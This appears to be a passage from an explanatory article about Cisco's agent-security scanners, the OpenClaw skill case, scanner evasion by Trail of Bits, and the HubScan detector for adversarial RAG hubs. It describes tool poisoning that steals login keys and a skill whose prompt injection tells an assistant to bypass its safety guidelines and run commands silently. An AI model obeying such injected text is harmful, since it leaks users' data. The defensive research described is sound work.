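| MCP Scanner | A running MCP server, its source code, or saved lists of its tools | AI Defense; comparison of code with its description | A safe or unsafe verdict on each tool, with severity and type of threat |
| A2A Scanner | Agent Cards, source code, live agents or agent directories | Format rules; suspicious links and commands; tests of the live agent | A list of threats with severities |
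| Skill Scanner | One agent skill or a whole collection | Tracing of data through code; known malware; AI Defense | Findings with severity and file location |

Cisco's *MCP Scanner* reads the same material an agent would, including tool descriptions and the server's general instructions. In *AI Security at Cisco and Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* (2026), Amy Chang, who works on AI security research at Cisco, gives the example of a code-search tool whose description contains a hidden instruction to read the user's login keys and send them to an outside address. The scanner labels the hidden instruction "tool poisoning" and rates it High.

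If a company has the server's source code, the scanner can also compare the code's behavior with its documentation. This might expose the Daily Wallpaper attack from the ETDI paper, where the code starts searching private files while the signed description stays the same. The check is less useful for a remote server, because the provider may not run the code it publishes. Cisco listed rug pulls among the dangers when it launched the tool, but a clean scan covers only the version scanned, so a company would have to repeat the scan to catch a later change.

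Cisco's *A2A Security Scanner* checks whether an Agent Card follows the protocol's format and then tests the agent behind it. It rates an unencrypted connection as High, a card whose address does not match the agent's as Medium, and a missing status page as Low. The launch post, *The Rise of Agent Networks*, recommends the format checks to people who run agent directories, since a badly formed card can cause failures even without malicious intent. The address check would not stop every forged card of the kind described in the 2025 A2A paper, because an attacker who controls a look-alike domain can make the two addresses match. Only the other checks could then detect the imitation.

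An agent skill is a folder of instructions, scripts and files that gives an agent a new ability, such as formatting reports in a company's style. The main instructions are ordinary text, which the agent follows when a task calls for the skill. Many people download skills from public marketplaces. A malicious skill can do harm through the code the agent runs or the text it follows, so a scanner has to examine both.

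By default, Cisco's *Skill Scanner* runs only three checks. It applies pattern rules to all files, verifies compiled Python code, and follows data through chains of commands, for example from a password file to a program that sends it over the internet. Users have to switch on the other checks, including analysis by a language model and a search for known malware through VirusTotal. They can also use a language model to remove likely false alarms. A "safe" result means only that the scanner found nothing rated High or Critical, so a skill with lesser warnings can still pass.

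### Narajala's part in the tools

Teams at Cisco built the scanners, and there is little public evidence of which parts Narajala worked on. He probably had no part in the first version of MCP Scanner. The software directory entry *MCP Scanner* gives the release date as 24 September 2025, before he joined the company. He may have worked on later versions.

Narajala's author page on Cisco's blog lists the A2A Scanner launch post, and he co-wrote the post that introduced Skill Scanner. These bylines are good evidence that he helped present the tools, but they do not show who designed or programmed them.

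The most specific record of his work concerns a security flaw in Skill Scanner. Early versions included an optional server that accepted connections from other computers, which could let an attacker upload files or use up the machine's memory. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26057* (February 2026) credits Richard Tweed with finding and fixing the flaw and Narajala with "release engineering", which normally means preparing and publishing the corrected version, so he was doing practical work on the software by then.

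Narajala's GitHub page shows about 2,500 stars for Skill Scanner, 1,100 for MCP Scanner and 164 for A2A Scanner. GitHub users star projects they like or want to find again, so the numbers indicate interest more than use.

### The OpenClaw post

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that became popular very quickly in early 2026, at first under the names Clawdbot and Moltbot. It runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through apps such as WhatsApp. It can run commands, edit files, control a browser and manage email, and it remembers earlier conversations.

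Chang, Narajala and Habler introduced Skill Scanner on Cisco's blog, using the assistant OpenClaw as their example. They admired what OpenClaw could do but called its security "an absolute nightmare". As evidence, they scanned a skill named "What Would Elon Do?", which had reached first place in OpenClaw's skill registry through inflated popularity.

The scanner reported nine problems, two of them Critical and five High. One Critical finding was an instruction to send data, without the user noticing, to a server controlled by the skill's author. The other was a prompt injection telling the assistant to bypass its safety guidelines and run the command without asking. The High findings included shell commands embedded in the skill and a harmful payload in its files.

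The authors give several reasons for companies to worry about a personal assistant. Employees may install one at work without telling anyone, and it can then leak data in ways that ordinary monitoring tools miss. Those tools also have difficulty recognising an attack whose harmful part is a written instruction. Faked popularity can spread a bad skill widely before anyone reviews it. The authors also warn that a skill deserves no more trust for being stored on the user's own disk.

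One chosen skill is enough to show that such an attack is possible and that a high ranking is a poor guide to safety, but it provides little evidence about how common malicious skills are or whether OpenClaw is worse than other agents. Chang and colleagues write that OpenClaw "fails decisively", but their results describe the skill's files, not what OpenClaw did with them. Another agent with the same permissions might have followed the same instructions.

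To suggest the scale of the problem, they cite other researchers who found at least one vulnerability in 26% of 31,000 skills. Many of those vulnerabilities could be honest mistakes. *AI Agent Skill Security Scanners*, an online guide that appears to draw on the same research, reports that 26.1% of skills had vulnerabilities but only 5.2% showed likely malicious intent.

Cisco also has a commercial interest in raising the alarm, since the post promotes a scanner that can use Cisco's paid service. In a comment below the post, a reader shared text from their own OpenClaw assistant, which attributed the danger more to how people configure and use the agent than to the agent itself. This has some merit, since an assistant cannot leak files it cannot access. But limiting its access would also make it less useful, and Chang and colleagues quote an acknowledgement in OpenClaw's documentation that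 no set-up is "perfectly secure".

### The limits of scanning

Samuel Judson and Tjaden Hess report in Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) that malicious skills they wrote got past several scanners, including Cisco's. They conclude that scanning cannot reliably detect such skills. They also sent Cisco changes to strengthen its tool. Their test is good evidence that a determined attacker can evade Cisco's scanner, but it does not measure what share of ordinary malicious skills the scanner catches, and that share is not known.

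Cisco is not known to have replied publicly. In its documentation, it makes a milder version of the same point, describing the scanner's coverage as incomplete, warning that a clean result does not guarantee safety, and recommending human review for high-risk uses. Trail of Bits goes further and advises companies to keep their own collections of trusted skills instead of letting staff and agents pick from public marketplaces.

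Cisco also released a scanner for code editors, which includes Skill Scanner, on 21 April 2026, according to VentureBeat. One post on Narajala's author page is about the AI agents in these editors.

In a later post, *Protect enterprise coding agents with Cisco DefenseClaw and NVIDIA OpenShell*, Narajala presents a way to run coding agents in NVIDIA sandboxes, with access rules tied to the signed-in user. According to Cisco's *What is DefenseClaw?*, the Cisco part scans skills and MCP servers before they run, inspects the agent's tool calls, and records every decision. This defence depends less on recognising an attack, because a well-configured sandbox can keep a malicious skill away from a file even when every scan has missed the skill. The post's byline is the only known evidence of Narajala's part in DefenseClaw.

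### Adversarial hubness

An attacker can also attack a model through a company's own documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection for documents related to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. It converts each document and question into an embedding, a list of numbers that acts as coordinates, and picks the documents closest to the question.

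Some documents naturally lie close to many different questions, and researchers call them hubs. In adversarial hubness, an attacker makes a hub on purpose so that the search returns it for many unrelated questions. A prompt injection in that document could then affect many users. The attacker must be able to add or change a document, and must know which embedding model the system uses and roughly what people ask it.

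*HubScan* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, February 2026) describes an open-source tool for finding such documents. Narajala is the second of five authors. To show how serious the problem can be, the paper cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who used only 100 sample queries to build a hub that became the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries.

The tool runs thousands of sample queries and measures how often each document appears among the nearest results, giving more weight to higher places. This is the document's hub rate. The tool then works out how unusual the rate is. An ordinary z-score would use the mean and standard deviation, but a strong hub distorts both. The tool therefore uses a robust z-score, based on the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median. The usual formula, for a document with hub rate *h*,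 is:

z = (*h* − median) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant, 1.4826, makes the result comparable to an ordinary z-score when the data follow a bell curve. Suppose seven documents have hub rates of 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 40%. The median is 4. The distances from it are 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 36, and their median, the MAD, is 1. The last document scores 36 ÷ 1.4826, or about 24, far above 5, the level at which the authors treat a document as a possible threat. Its ordinary z-score would be only about 2.4.

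Several other detectors add to this score:

- **Cluster spread** groups the queries by topic and measures how evenly a document's appearances are spread among them, from 0 for a single topic to 1 for a perfectly even spread.
- **Stability** measures whether a document keeps appearing after small random changes to the queries.
- **Domain detection** repeats the count within one subject, to find a hub aimed only at, say, medical questions.
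- **Cross-modal detection** looks for items that appear too often for another type of query, such as text that keeps turning up in image searches.
- **Deduplication** finds near-identical copies, in case an attacker plants several.

The robust z-score has the most influence, with a default weight of 1. Domain and cross-modal detection each have a weight of 0.5, cluster spread 0.3 and stability 0.2.

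The team planted hubs in three collections of about 5,000 items each: Food-101 (pictures of food), MS-COCO (pictures of everyday scenes) and FiQA (financial texts). In each picture collection, nine of the ten hubs scored in the top ten and all ten scored in the top 20. In FiQA, the five hubs had the five highest scores. A person checking the tool's warnings would therefore have found nearly all the hubs quickly.

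These results are strong for hubs that target every topic and were made by an attacker who ignores the detector. Hubs aimed at one subject were harder to find. In a test with ten of them, 15 harmless general hubs took all the top places and the detector found none of the ten. It found all ten after the researchers restricted the search to the right subject, but a real defender would not know which subject to choose and would have to check each one. The researchers have not yet tested attackers who adapt to the detector.

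Detection also became less reliable as planted items made up more of the collection. On a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, the robust z-score fell from 1 to 0.62 on computer code when the planted share rose from 2% to 30%. The authors reasonably consider such large attacks unlikely and easier to notice in other ways.

The case for the extra detectors is mixed. On Food-101, the robust z-score alone put eight of the ten hubs in the top ten, and adding cluster spread raised this to ten. The full set of detectors found nine, so the others may have made the result slightly worse. A more basic problem is that the stability test gives higher scores to documents that keep appearing when the queries change, but Habler and colleagues also credit it with catching a fragile kind of hub that tends to disappear. Under their scoring method, fragility should make a document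 look less suspicious.

The paper reports that reviewing the top 0.1% of items catches every hub in the picture collections. This cannot be right as written either, because 0.1% is only five or six items and each collection had ten hubs. The main results do not depend on this error.

To estimate false alarms, the team ran the tool on a million ordinary web passages. None of the passages the tool selected for review scored above 10, while planted hubs in earlier tests had scored 13 to 17. A cut-off of 10 would separate the two groups, but they come from different collections, so planting hubs among the million passages would have been a better test.

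Chang, Habler and Narajala present the tool to a wider audience in *Your Model's Memory Has Been Compromised*. They support their warning with "real-world incidents" involving Google's Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Both were demonstrations by security researchers in which a single document misled the system, and the paper does not identify either document as a hub. They also say that the research is the technical foundation for the supply-chain part of AI Defense. This is the clearest known link between Narajala's published research and a Cisco product.
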